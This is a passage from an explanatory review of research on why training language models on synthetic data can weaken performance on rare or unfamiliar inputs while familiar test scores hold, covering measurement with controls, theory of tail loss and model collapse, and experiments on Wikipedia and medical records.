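# Why training on synthetic data can weaken a model on unfamiliar inputs while its familiar test scores hold

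## What the pattern is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of example text to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People wrote most of the examples that early models learned from. Developers now add synthetic data, which is text that a model produced, largely because human-written examples take time and labour to produce. Test scores often go up as a result. Some studies have found that the model does as well as before, or better, on questions like those in its training, but worse on rare questions or new kinds of question. Other studies looked for this loss and found little or none, and a few found that synthetic data helped on new kinds of question. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers tested and what they compared the model with.

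### Familiar, rare and new questions

If a pupil practises long division on 500 problems from one textbook chapter, those problems are the training set. An in-distribution (ID) test would use new problems of the same kinds from that chapter. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test would use problems that differ in kind, domain or difficulty, such as a story problem in which the pupil must first work out that division is needed.

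An exam score can hide a loss of skill on rare questions. Suppose one problem in fifty in the chapter has a zero in the middle of its answer, as 4,824 ÷ 8 = 603 does. These problems are in-distribution because they belong to the chapter, but they lie in the distribution's tail, which contains its rare cases. A 100-question exam has about two of them. A pupil who has forgotten how to handle zeros loses about two points, and a two-point gain on the other 98 questions would leave the total score unchanged.

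Statisticians have names for the two quantities. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define population risk as the expected loss over all real data and tail risk as the expected loss over the rare cases alone. If rare cases make up a share q of the data, then

population risk = (1 − q) × risk on common cases + q × tail risk.

With q at 2 percent, a fall of 50 points in accuracy on the tail moves the overall score by one point.

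Real tests do not always separate rare inputs from new ones. Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "The nurse called the plumber" does not imply "The plumber called the nurse", although the two share every word. Researchers built a test set called HANS around such traps. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), an early example of its use, took HANS as the OOD test for models trained on MultiNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs, and took MultiNLI's own development set as the ID test. But MultiNLI also contains a few such traps, so HANS concentrates on a kind of example that is rare in the training data rather than new. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) counted them in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* Among roughly 392,000 training pairs, 2,139 have a second sentence that uses only words from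 the first and follows from it. In another 241, the second sentence has the same overlap but does not follow. A model that took shared words as proof would be right on about nine in ten of those pairs, and its errors on the rest would barely lower its MultiNLI score.

The 2019 work also found that models with similar in-distribution scores generalized very differently, even without synthetic data. Comparing one pair of trained models is therefore weak evidence of synthetic data's effect, since part of any out-of-distribution gap between them may come from random variation between training runs.

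### Four ways generated text enters training

In the most familiar arrangement, another model writes the examples. Zhang and Pavlick trained one copy of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to write labelled sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI. It produced about 1.8 million pairs, and they trained a second copy on samples of up to 73,080 of them. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) used much larger Google models for the same task and balanced the examples by domain, length and label. The aim was to improve the trained model on unfamiliar domains, and the paper reports success.

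A model can also learn from its own unfiltered output. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned a sequence of models on text the models themselves had generated. Nobody checks the text between rounds, so mistakes and omissions can pass from one round to the next.

When questions have known answers, a model's solutions can be filtered for correctness. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, had a model write 50 solutions to each question, trained it on those whose final answer matched the known one, and repeated the cycle. The filter checks only the final answer, so it doesn't keep the remaining solutions varied. A hard question also drops out of that round's training set if all 50 attempts fail.

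The remaining way is to show the model a correct solution while it writes its own. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, placed a correct solution under each question and asked the model to solve the question again. On 100 mathematics problems that were hard for the model, its average score rose from 0.30 to 0.98. Such answers are almost all correct, but the model wrote them using information it will not have when solving a new problem.

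In self-distillation, a variant of this method, the model first attempts a problem without being given the solution. A copy of the model that is given the solution then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in that attempt, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The term "synthetic data" is an awkward fit here because the copy supplies only the training targets and not the text.

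Text from any source can change the model in more than one way. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a question with a given answer, and training makes each token of that answer more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no given solution. The model writes a group of answers to one question, a checker scores them, and training makes an answer more probable if it scored above the group's average and less probable if it scored below it.

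Researchers often score the results with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while a second model solves each problem on half of its tries. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. At k = 16, the first model is still at 50 percent and the second is close to 100 percent, so a large k can reveal a loss of variety that pass@1 does not.

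### Two comparisons with a control

Measuring the pattern requires a control, which is the same model trained on human data or by another method, with the same questions and effort. The pattern is present when the model trained on synthetic data scores about as well as the control on familiar tests but worse on unfamiliar inputs.

- On the ID test, the model trained on synthetic data scores level with the control or higher.
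- On the OOD test, it scores lower than the control.

In an invented example, the control scores 85 on the ID test and 70 on the OOD test, and the model trained on synthetic data scores 85 and 58. Someone who ran only the ID test would miss the 12-point gap on the OOD test.

The control is needed because comparing the model only with its own earlier self mixes the effect of the synthetic data with the effect of training on these questions at all. Suppose the original model scored 74 on the OOD test before any of this training. The model trained on synthetic data has then lost 16 points, but the control has also lost 4, so only the other 12 are attributable to the synthetic data.

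*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured how harmful a model's replies to adversarial prompts became after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on text from small language models made the replies much more harmful, but so did fine-tuning on human text. Without the human text as a control, researchers would have attributed the harm to the text being machine-written. In one condition, human text raised the harmfulness scores of two Llama models by 1.93 and 0.90 points, against average rises of 0.06 and 0.01 for synthetic data.

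*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports a real case with numbers close to the invented ones. Jukić and Titov trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. The original model scored 61.4 on held-out problems from the same collection and 51.9 on other mathematics tests. After SFT on solutions that the model had written while it was shown a correct solution, it scored 80.8 and 39.4. After GRPO on the same problems, it scored 80.9 and 53.6. Both kinds of training therefore raised ID accuracy by about 19 points, but SFT also lowered OOD accuracy by 12.5 points.

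In practice, two ID scores can still count as level if they differ slightly. Jukić and Titov repeated the comparison on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from another family, where SFT scored 73.8 on the ID test and GRPO scored 74.7. That 0.9-point difference is too small to treat the two as unequal, because the SFT score had a standard deviation of 3.0 across ten runs. The OOD scores on the same model differed by 4.8 points, more than twice the spread between runs of either method.

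The choice of control also limits what a gap can prove. Zhang and Pavlick's control is about as clean as possible, since it uses the same starting model and the same number of examples, with human-written pairs in place of generated ones. GRPO is a different sort of control, because a model trained with it also learns from text it wrote itself. Jukić and Titov's 14-point OOD gap therefore cannot show that synthetic text is worse than human text. It compares imitating solutions written with the answer in view to reinforcing unaided attempts, and these procedures differ in more than one way.

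### Ordinary overfitting

A model overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it scores high on its training examples but lower on unseen examples from the same source. A model that scores 99 on its training examples and 78 on the ID test has overfitted. It has learned particular answers, or features peculiar to those examples. An ID test is the standard way to detect this. In the invented example above, the model trained on synthetic data passes that check because it scores 85 on unseen questions, the same as the control.

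An overfitted model may well do badly on an OOD test too, so a low OOD score alone cannot distinguish overfitting from the pattern described here. The ID test must also use problems the model has not trained on. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined SDPO, a self-distillation method whose published coding gains were measured on the training problems themselves. They split the problems into two halves and trained on one. With SDPO, Qwen3-8B gained 23.1 points on the half it trained on and lost 2.5 on the other, while GRPO gained 3.7 on that unseen half. The SDPO result is overfitting, although it looked like progress in the original evaluation. A steady ID score on unseen problems rules out this basic form of overfitting, and researchers also use further checks, such as stopping training early.

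### No settled name, and several meanings of "OOD"

The pattern has no agreed name. Wu and colleagues call their version "self-improvement reversal", in which pass@1 rises over rounds of self-training while solution variety and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance decline. Zhang and Pavlick use "blindspots" for inputs on which a model does worse than it does overall, and they test whether synthetic data deepens them.

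The best-known related term is "model collapse", which usually refers to models that learn from one another's output over several generations. It is a poor label for a single round of training with a steady ID score. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 publications. Several concern a rise in average loss, but the pattern can occur without one. The closest definition is the disappearance of real tail data, which some authors call "coverage collapse", but this covers only rare cases, not new kinds of question. In December 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted that the field still had no general definition.

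"OOD" is no more uniform. The label always means "unlike the training questions", and studies differ over which likeness they remove.

| Study | Training questions | OOD test | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Pavlick | General sentence pairs | HANS, adversarial sentence pairs | A common shortcut stops working |
| Wu and colleagues | GSM8K, mathematical word problems | Algebra from the MATH collection, in five levels of difficulty | Source and difficulty |
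| Kim and colleagues | Competition mathematics | AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two competition papers | Source and difficulty |
| Jukić and Titov | Competition mathematics | Four other mathematics tests; separately, three coding tests | Source and difficulty; for code, the domain |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | One of biology, chemistry, materials science, physics or tool use | The other four | The subject |

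In the last of these, physics is the ID test for one model and part of the OOD test for another. None of the tests is completely unfamiliar to the model. Qwen3-8B answered 59.2 percent of the physics questions correctly before Adhinarta and colleagues trained it, so a later drop in its physics score means it lost an ability it already had.

The size of a drop is hard to compare across such tests because guessing earns more on some than on others. HANS has two possible labels, so guessing earns a substantial score. The science questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 30.5 percent in biology, and a model can hardly lose 12 points from there, whatever its training has done to it. On a competition problem that asks for a number, guessing earns almost nothing, and a strong model's score can drop much further.

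## Theory: how rare cases disappear while the average holds

A large loss on rare questions barely lowers an ID score because those questions make up so little of the test. If they are 1 percent of it, a model whose accuracy on them falls from 90 percent to zero loses 0.9 points overall, and a gain of about 0.9 points on the common questions offsets that loss. Statisticians have also worked out why training on generated text would lower accuracy on rare questions, mostly using models far simpler than a language model.

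### A worked example

Suppose there are 199 kinds of questions. Each of 99 common kinds has a probability of 0.01 and each of 100 rare kinds has a probability of 0.0001, so the rare kinds together make up 1 percent of all questions. A first model scores 90 percent on every kind. It writes 10,000 training examples, drawing each kind with its true probability, and a second model learns from those examples alone. Assume the second model scores 90 percent on any kind it has seen at least once and 0 percent on the rest.

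Each rare kind appears once on average, but some appear two or three times and others not at all. The probability that 10,000 draws all miss a given rare kind is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 0.37. About 37 of the 100 rare kinds are therefore absent from the training set, while the chance of missing a common kind is negligible. On a test made only of rare questions, the second model scores 0.63 × 90, or about 57 percent. Its ID score is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 57, or about 89.7 percent, a drop of 0.3 points.

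A 1,000-question ID test would not reveal this. At a score of 90 percent, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or just under one point, about three times the drop. Reducing the standard error to half the drop would take more than 30,000 questions. On a 100-question test with one question on each rare kind, the expected score falls from 90 to 57 percent.

The second model then writes the 10,000 examples that train the third, and so on. A kind that has vanished cannot return, and chance removes more kinds in every round. If q is the share of rare kinds lost so far, the total share lost after the next round is about exp(q − 1). This gives 37 percent after one round, 53 percent after two and 73 percent after five, when the ID score is still 89.3.

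The first round shows no harm from synthetic data, because a control trained on 10,000 human-written examples would also miss about 37 rare kinds and score 57 on the rare-only test. A generator that reproduced the real distribution perfectly would therefore do no damage in a single round. The model does worse than the control when the generator has itself learned from a limited sample, as happens from the second round on, or when developers set the generator to favour likely outputs.

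### Sampling settings

Developers often set the temperature below 1. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting adjusts those probabilities before the model picks one. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. If the same adjustment is applied to whole kinds of question in the worked example, a common kind goes from 100 times as likely as a rare one to 10,000 times as likely. The rare share of the generated data falls from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. A temperature of 0.9 leaves a rare share of 0.6 percent.

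Top-p sampling keeps the most likely outputs until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.99, the probabilities of the 99 common kinds add up to p, so every rare kind disappears in one round.

| How the training data arose | Rare kinds lost | Rare-only score | ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind included | 0% | 90 | 90.0 |
| One round, unaltered probabilities | 37% | 57 | 89.7 |
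| Five rounds, unaltered probabilities | 73% | 24 | 89.3 |
| One round, temperature 0.9 | 55% | 41 | 89.5 |
| One round, temperature 0.5 | 99% | 1 | 89.1 |
| One round, top-p at 0.99 | 100% | 0 | 89.1 |

The loss stays hidden only if the cut is limited to the rare kinds. With p at 0.95, the cut would also remove four common kinds and lower the ID score to 85.5, a drop that would probably show up on a 1,000-question test.

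Real generators apply these settings token by token, so their effect on a whole kind of question is less regular than the table shows. An unusual solution may need several unlikely tokens, and the settings make each of them even less likely. Developers can counteract this by requesting particular kinds of example, as in the 2024 work on natural language inference, where the generated pairs were balanced by domain, length and label.

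### Training only on model output

The worked example is a small case of a model that Seddik, Chen and colleagues analyse in full in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024). They fix one context (one preceding stretch of text) and study the probabilities of the tokens that could follow it. Each generation estimates those probabilities by counting tokens in n samples from the generation before. They prove that this process always ends in what they call total collapse, where the model gives all the probability to a single token. Each token's chance of being the one left equals its original probability, so the remaining token is usually a common one.

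Their formulas also show that someone monitoring overall diversity, or waiting for total collapse, would miss the loss of most of the tail. One measure of diversity is the probability that two random draws differ. In their model, this probability is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. In the worked example, it would fall from 99.01 to 98.96 percent over five rounds, while 73 percent of the rare kinds vanished. By their lower bound, total collapse would take at least about 9,950 rounds.

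Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how likely individual words are to survive the same kind of process. A word that occurs λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. A word that occurs 100 times has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds. For a word that occurs once, their exact recursion gives about a 27 percent chance of surviving five rounds, which matches the worked example. They also ran the process on a standard Wikipedia corpus, using simple models that predict words from short word sequences and generating a million tokens per round. The number of surviving words stayed within their bounds.

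The mathematics of Seddik and colleagues is consistent with that of Suresh and colleagues, although the first group calls total collapse relatively fast and the second calls forgetting slow. In both cases the time scale grows with the number of samples, so rare things disappear quickly. The descriptions differ because Seddik and colleagues have in mind a single context, for which even a huge corpus may hold few examples, while Suresh and colleagues have in mind frequent words in a large corpus.

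Both analyses assume that every round discards the real data and that the estimates match the sample's frequencies exactly or nearly. Seddik and colleagues describe the first assumption as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. The second assumption leaves out errors made by the training procedure, so the theorems isolate the losses that come from finite samples.

### Why more generated examples may not help

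Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out when generating more examples fails to supply missing kinds of input. They rank kinds of input from most to least frequent and give the kind at rank i a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law. Their learner is a lookup table, which answers correctly on every kind in its training data and fails on every other kind. With T real examples, its average error falls in proportion to T^(−(1 − 1/β)).

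Now suppose the generator never produces any kind beyond rank k. With T generated examples, the average error scales as

T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1)).

The second term does not depend on T, so once T passes roughly k^β, further examples from the same generator bring almost no improvement. For example, if β = 2 and k = 100, the plateau begins at around 10,000 examples, and the kinds beyond rank 100 hold about 0.6 percent of the probability. The learner's average accuracy ends up at about 99.4 percent, even though it fails every question beyond rank 100.

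The cut does not have to come from top-p. A generator that learned from T₀ examples has an effective cut near rank T₀^(1/β), because it has rarely seen anything beyond that. Lower temperature thins the tail instead of cutting it. It changes the exponent from β to β/τ, and the error then keeps falling, only more slowly. With β = 2, a tenfold reduction in error takes 100 times as much real data, but 10,000 times as much data generated at temperature 0.5. (The paper's prose gives the thinner tail a smaller exponent, but its formulas require a larger one.)

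Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the idea on computing the greatest common divisor of two random integers. The divisor is k with a probability proportional to k^(−2), so large divisors are rare. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 300 million examples of this task, then trained a new model only on its answers. Large divisors were missing from those answers, and the new model failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on correct data had learned. This is better evidence than the lookup table because a transformer can generalise, but arithmetic with a single right answer is very different from open-ended text.

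### Adding real data

If the 10,000 real examples in the worked example stay in the training set every round, no kind among them can vanish, so the loss stays at 37 percent instead of rising to 73. Seddik and colleagues proved a related result for training on N real examples plus n synthetic ones from the latest model. The expected distance between the first trained model and any later one has an upper limit that does not grow with the number of generations. However, their bound guarantees a small distance only if n grows no faster than the logarithm of N. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger amounts of synthetic data may be harmless. The distance is also measured from the first trained model rather than the real distribution, so it does not include the original 37 percent loss.

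In *A Tale of Tails*, even a small share of real data eventually lets the error fall again. If a share π of the data is real, the plateau lasts until T reaches about k^β/π. The error then falls at its old rate, but only the real examples count. In the case above, with 2 percent real data, the plateau would end at on the order of 500,000 examples. Adding real examples from the tail alone can also work, but they have to start close to the cut. If they start much deeper in the tail, the kinds in between remain uncovered and the error stays at the plateau.

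In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues concluded that adding training data can stop improving a model when as little as 1 percent of the data is synthetic. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The synthetic examples have the same distribution of inputs as the real ones, but their labels come from a shifted rule. As the total amount of data grows, the extra error tends towards p² times a constant, where p is the synthetic share and the constant measures the shift. The error therefore never reaches zero while p stays fixed.

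The two results differ because the generated data has different faults. In *A Tale of Tails*, the generated examples are correct but incomplete, so real examples can fill the gaps. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the labels are inaccurate, and a model that fits one rule to all the data averages their errors into that rule. Because the remaining error scales with the square of the synthetic share, a 1 percent share leaves one ten-thousandth of the error that wholly synthetic data would. That is noticeable only when all other error is very small. This error is an average over ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show how the model does on rare ones.

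Schaeffer and colleagues also stress the assumption about whether each round's data replaces the earlier data or is added to it. Most early warnings about collapse assumed replacement. Later work, which they review, found that average error grows without limit under replacement but stays bounded when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. In his master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) strengthened similar results for linear regression and for repeatedly fitted normal distributions. He proved that collapse happens with probability one in individual runs, not just on average across many runs, unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data stays in use. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing if the other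 model learns only from stable sources.

These reassuring results mostly concern average error, which can hold steady while the tail disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues say nobody had yet connected the other notions of collapse to the way data accumulates. They predict that average error will not rise catastrophically in models trained on web text, but that some of the real data's tail will be lost, and they say it is unclear how much or how fast.

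### Competing definitions of model collapse

After five rounds, the worked example counts as model collapse under some of the eight definitions collected by Schaeffer and colleagues, but not under others.

| Collapse means | Does the example qualify? |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in average error | No, the ID score has fallen 0.7 points |
| Any rise in average error compared with real data | Yes, by about 0.3 points against the control |
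| Average error that grows without limit | No, since at most every answer can be wrong |
| Variance that shrinks towards zero | It has barely begun to shrink |
| A changed relation between amount of data and error | One sample size cannot settle this |
| Real clusters of data that vanish or blur together | Only if a rare kind counts as a cluster |
| Real tail data that vanishes | Yes, 73 percent of rare kinds are gone |
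| Output unlike anything in the real data | No, sampling never adds a kind |

Researchers have disagreed over whether a single graph shows collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a model of face images whose error doubled by the fifth round of training on accumulating data and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Another team pointed out that the error had stopped rising and cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

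A proof of collapse may also concern something other than the tails, even in a paper that defines collapse as tail loss. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who popularised the term, described an early stage in which models lose information about the tails. One of their theorems shows that when a normal distribution is fitted repeatedly, each time to samples from the previous fit, the expected error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split that error into its parts and found that it grows because the average drifts away from its true value. The variance does shrink, and the tails vanish with it, but this does not cause the error to grow.

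*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes another definition, which does not average over runs. It defines collapse as a lasting distance between the model's parameters and the true ones that becomes almost certain after many rounds of training. It argues that an average over many hypothetical sequences of models is of limited use to a developer, who trains only one. This seems reasonable, but the distance between parameters still does not show whether what the model has lost is common or rare.

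### Repeated pseudo-labels

Two analyses from 2026 cover the case where the questions are real and only the answers, called pseudo-labels, are synthetic. Rare inputs cannot drop out of the data in this case, but information is still lost.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies linear regression with more features than training examples. The first model learns from noisy real labels. It then labels a fresh set of inputs, the next model fits those labels, and the cycle repeats. Because the examples are too few to determine every weight, each new model keeps only the part of the previous one that affects the labels in its own sample. The early rounds can improve predictions because much of what they remove is noise. Later rounds remove mostly real signal, and the error rises again.

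Some of the signal goes much faster than the rest. In their simplest case, the signal lies along a single direction in which the inputs have variance s. After t refits, the share of it that survives is

(s / (s + τ))^(t + 1),

where τ is the ratio of features to examples, minus one. Take twice as many features as examples, so that τ = 1. After five refits, a signal along a direction with s = 25 keeps 79 percent of its strength, and a signal along a direction with s = 1 keeps less than 2 percent. For a signal of given size, a weak direction also contributes less to average error, because ordinary inputs hardly vary along it. Losing it is the regression counterpart of losing a rare kind of question.

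The effect occurs only when there are fewer examples than features, because with at least as many examples as features, each refit reproduces the previous model exactly. The analysis also assumes normally distributed inputs and noise only in the first set of labels.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, examined an earlier step, in which a statistician with thousands of candidate variables keeps only those that appear most related to the labels. When the labels come from a chain of models, the ranking drifts and relevant variables can be dropped. They tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression variables. When they used pseudo-labels to choose the variables, predictions got worse even though they fitted the final model on real labels, because those labels could not make up for the missing variables.

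Keeping some real labels in every round slowed the drift in their analysis, and accumulating data could prevent the loss under certain conditions. But where correlations between variables had already reversed the true ranking, a larger sample only estimated the wrong ranking more precisely. Language models have no explicit step that discards variables, so the analysis applies to them only loosely. It still suggests one way a loss could persist after later training on good data, though this would need a direct test.

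### What remains open about new kinds of question

The case that training on synthetic data loses rare cases is fairly strong. Finite samples omit some rare cases, common sampling settings omit more, and the losses barely change the average score. Very little of this applies to kinds of question that were never in the original data. The lookup table fails on all such questions whether its training data came from people or from a model, so it predicts no difference between a model trained on synthetic data and a control trained on human data. In the two analyses of purely synthetic training, the tokens and words are unrelated symbols, so learning one does not help with another.

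The regression model of Wu, Yang and Sun comes closest to predicting this pattern. If training inputs vary little along some direction, losing the signal in that direction adds little error on similar test inputs. If the variance of new inputs along that direction is 25 times as large, the formula for prediction error makes the error from the same lost signal 25 times as large. The same loss would then produce a steady ID score and a poor OOD score. This is an implication of the formula, but their results for this simple case don't test it, because they use training and test inputs with the same distribution.

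Language models carry skills from one kind of question to another, so the real losses could be smaller or larger than these theoretical models predict. A model that has never seen a rare kind of division problem may solve it anyway from what it learned on common ones, and the worked example would then overstate the damage. But rare examples may also keep a model from relying on a shortcut. If a generator left out the few MultiNLI pairs that break the shared-words shortcut, the model could lose its main evidence against it and do badly across a whole test set like HANS. None of the theorems establishes which effect is larger.

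Performance on new questions can also fall without rare questions disappearing first. Generated solutions can differ from human ones in every example, common or rare, for instance by expressing less uncertainty along the way. A theory based only on which kinds of question are present would not account for such a change.

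## Experiments that retrain models on model output over several generations

Researchers have also run the retraining cycle with neural networks because these, unlike lookup tables, can carry a skill from one kind of question to another. Rare content disappears in these experiments, broadly as the theory predicts. But in most of them the ordinary test scores get worse too, so an in-distribution (ID) test would have revealed the damage.

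### A small model trained on Wikipedia

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. From each block, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the cycle for nine generations. They ran the whole process five times with different random seeds.

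They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 34 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the WikiText-2 test before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When no human text stayed in the training data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models. That would put them between 54 and 62, much worse than 34 but far better than 115, so they kept much of the improvement from fine-tuning on the real articles. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and perplexity rose only slightly. These models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the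 human text.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of tail information early collapse. In late collapse, a model's output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. To look for these changes, they used the first model, which was trained on real articles, to calculate the probability of text generated by later models. Later models generated more text that was highly probable under the first model. They also generated some passages that the first model would almost never have produced, so errors were accumulating while variety shrank.

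Part of the loss probably comes from how the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which tracks several continuations at once (five here) and keeps the most probable. This favours common wording, as a low temperature does. A real network may also be unable to represent the true distribution, a source of error that the theorems on finite samples leave out.

The familiar score got worse in this experiment, so it does not show a hidden loss. Gizmodo quoted Shumailov describing early collapse as "losing performance on minority data", but the language-model experiment measured average perplexity, without scoring rare passages separately or testing on another kind of text. The version with no human data is more extreme than real training, since developers still have their old articles. It is a little milder than it looks, though, because every generated passage continued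 a real one, so human text still determined the topics.

### Medical records

Medicine is a natural place to look for tail loss because many of its most important findings are rare. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) retrained models on model output over several generations, using six kinds of medical data.

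| Data | Number | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 216,307 | GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019 |
| Clinical notes from several specialties | 790 | GPT-2 |
| Notes on glaucoma patients | 1,000 | Qwen3-8B |
| Discharge instructions, written from a patient's diagnoses and medications | 9,464 | A larger version of GPT-2 |
| Chest X-rays paired with reports | 9,781 | R2GenGPT, which writes a report from an image |
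| Chest X-rays alone | 5,534 | An image generator |

Each experiment trained one model on real data and then four more generations, each only on the output of the one before. Every new model started from the same pretrained weights, so damage could pass from one generation to the next only through the data.

By the fourth generation, rare findings such as masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample of the generated chest X-ray reports, while pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart still did. The vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. In the clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

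An ordinary test on real clinical notes would have revealed a problem after one round of synthetic training, before most of the medical terms had disappeared. Perplexity on real notes rose from 17 for the first model to 81 after that round and 787 after four.

In the glaucoma notes, terms for the subtypes of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent, even though the vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. The new words were mostly irrelevant, so measuring variety by vocabulary size alone could have missed this loss. The vocabulary may have grown because the generator used a setting that penalises repetition.

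The reports written from X-ray images show that real inputs do not prevent the loss. R2GenGPT received the same real X-rays as input in every generation, yet the share of distinct reports fell from 96.2 to 0.9 percent and the vocabulary from 8,186 words to 94. In R2GenGPT, He and colleagues had frozen the language model and trained only the parts that process the image. The language model's weights never changed, so it cannot have lost the missing words, but it no longer received the image signals that had led it to use them. A collapse in what a model writes therefore does not necessarily mean that it has lost the knowledge.

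#### Confidence and accuracy

He and colleagues describe the later models as falsely confident, and one of the two measures they use for this is the models' perplexity on their own output. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per round, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on reports it had written, which means it predicted each next word with near certainty, and 211.5 on real ones. The low figure mostly reflects how repetitive the model's text had become, and it does not measure confidence in a diagnosis.

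He and colleagues also measured how often reports announced no acute findings although the X-ray showed a serious condition, which is closer to what a doctor would care about. This rate rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent, while the average detection rate for five critical conditions fell from 80 to 8 percent. The reports still averaged about 68 words, so they would have looked complete.

Some of the paper's results contradict each other. In one passage, detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82 to 30 percent. In another, the last model classifies 95 percent of all images as showing a collapsed lung and 95 percent as normal, which can hardly both be true. Effusions drop to near zero in one place and stay stable in another. The general loss of variety appears in most measurements, but the figures for individual conditions need confirmation.

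#### What the physicians found

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until each was fit for clinical use. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one summary per patient from each of four successive models. The physicians did not know which model had generated each one.

| Model that wrote the summary | Share of text the physicians changed | Share of generated text they kept |
|---|---|---|
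| Trained on real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| After one round of synthetic training | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| After two and three rounds | 87.6% on average | Below 22% |

The model trained on real summaries was already poor, since the physicians changed more than half of its text. One round of retraining on synthetic summaries made its output moderately worse, and a second made it much worse. This is good evidence that repeated retraining makes the text less useful, but weaker evidence about the effect of a single round. The results don't show whether rare cases suffered more than common ones.

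#### A comparison with real data

In one of the experiments, He and colleagues trained some classifiers on 5,000 real chest X-rays and others on 5,000 generated ones, then tested them all on the same 500 real images. The classifiers trained on real X-rays served as a control, separating the effect of synthetic data from that of training in general. The researchers measured how reliably a classifier ranks an image with a given condition above one without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers trained on generated X-rays scored 0.13 lower than the control on lung lesions and 0.08 lower on both fractures and effusions.

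Rarity alone does not explain the losses, because the classifiers also did worse on effusions, which appeared in 58 percent of the original images. He and colleagues suggest that the generated images lacked fine anatomical detail. The classifiers did worse on most other conditions as well, so this too is a general decline rather than a loss confined to rare conditions. The study included no tests on a new specialty or another unfamiliar kind of record.

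Full replacement is a severe assumption for medical records, because it would require AI to write every record in the next training set, with nobody correcting the mistakes. According to figures that He and colleagues cite, 31.5 percent of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in 2024, so records that mix human and generated text are much more likely. He and colleagues call their set-up accelerated and say that real contamination may be more gradual.

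### Fluent answers and wrong facts

A test of general knowledge comes closer to measuring how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on Wikipedia passages. They replaced 25, 50 or 100 percent of the passages with text the previous generation of the model had written. After each round, they asked the model 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. The training text contained no exam questions, so MMLU was out of distribution in format and partly in content.

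A model retrained on model output can pass through three stages. In the first, it keeps its knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. In the second, it still gives well-formed answers, but more of them are wrong. In the third, it stops answering sensibly and scores close to chance. In the experiment, the model reached the second stage early in the run when all the training text was synthetic, around the middle when half was, and late when a quarter was. Only the fully synthetic run reached the third stage.

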